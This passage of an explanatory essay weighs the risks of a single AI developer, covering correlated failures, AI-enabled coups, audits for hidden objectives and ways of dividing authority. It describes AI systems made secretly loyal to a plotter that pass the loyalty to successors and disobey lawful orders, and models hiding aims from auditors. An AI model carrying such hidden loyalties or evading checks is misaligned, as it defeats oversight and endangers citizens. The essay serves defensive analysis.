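A flaw in a widely used system can also spread before anyone has time to respond. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it about 80 minutes later. By then, it had crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Computers that ran other companies' security software kept working. If everyone relied on a single AI system, a flaw might affect all of them, and a flaw in a model's judgement might be much harder to notice than a crash.

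Keeping older versions as backups would make it easier to withdraw a faulty new version, but would not help if the older versions had the same fault. This could happen, for example, if older models had helped train newer ones and passed on a hidden aim.

Stopping a training run is much easier than stopping a service, because nobody relies on a model in training yet. A monopoly's regulator could therefore intervene most easily before release, if it could tell from tests at that stage that something was wrong.

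### How one developer could help someone seize power

People who try to seize a country normally need many others to help them. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.

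A plotter who headed an AI project might use its strongest models, which nobody else had, to work out how to make other AI systems secretly loyal to him. These systems would appear to obey the law and serve their users, and they could pass the loyalty on to the successors they helped to build. Once the armed forces and the government relied on them, they could disobey lawful orders at a chosen moment and follow the plotter's instead. A head of state might take a more direct route and replace officials, who could refuse orders, with AI that wouldn't.

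Having only one developer would remove several obstacles for plotters. No other company would have similarly strong models to use in defence, and few outside experts could find a secret loyalty in the developer's models. If all military AI came from that developer, one hidden instruction could reach the whole force. A single project would also have closer ties to the government, so plotters would have fewer people to persuade or deceive.

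Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and publish the rules those systems follow.
- They should protect training from tampering and have experts check models for secret loyalties.
- They should share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole use of them.
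- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup.

They would avoid centralising AI development at all unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

Checks for secret loyalties are still at an early stage. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not. Inspectors of a single developer would therefore need deep access. Someone planting a secret loyalty would also presumably hide it more carefully than researchers who wanted to give the auditors a fair test.

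Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government if one developer proves disloyal, but it gives citizens much less protection against a government that turns on them. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on how officials could use its AI, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), although a judge in a separate case had found that the Pentagon acted illegally (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon would have had more trouble getting around a sole developer's refusal, though the government might have taken the company over. Restrictions on official use are more likely to last if a law applies them to every supplier.

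Having several developers also helps only while their capabilities remain fairly close. Hadshar and Davidson worry that recursive self-improvement could let one pull far ahead. One of their remedies is to make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) as its best model. This would limit its lead, but it would also put powerful weights on more computers, giving thieves more chances to steal them.

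### Dividing authority inside one project

Supporters of a single project can reply that democracies already entrust armies and central banks to single organisations, and control them by dividing authority. An AI project could have separate bodies to train models, test them and decide who may use them. The law could also impose limits that Hadshar and Davidson consider, such as bans on lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media.

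A good design would make it harder to use the AI than to stop it. Suppose a legislature, a court and an independent safety board each appoint one keyholder. The project could need all three to agree before giving a model a dangerous new power, but any one could halt it. If each keyholder had an independent 20% chance of approving a disastrous order, the chance that all three approved would be 0.8%. If one president had chosen all three for their loyalty, that chance could be close to 100%.

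Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a design for a single project that seems nearly strong enough. A project's internal checks are only rules, which its leaders might ignore once they had enough power, whereas a company with rivals has to keep its customers to survive. Armies and central banks depend on thousands of people who can refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it. A project that replaced most of its staff with AI would lose that protection. To restore some of it, the project could keep people in the jobs that control access to the weights and train its AI systems to refuse orders those people hadn't approved. Outsiders would have to check that training before the systems became powerful enough to help their owners evade the checks.
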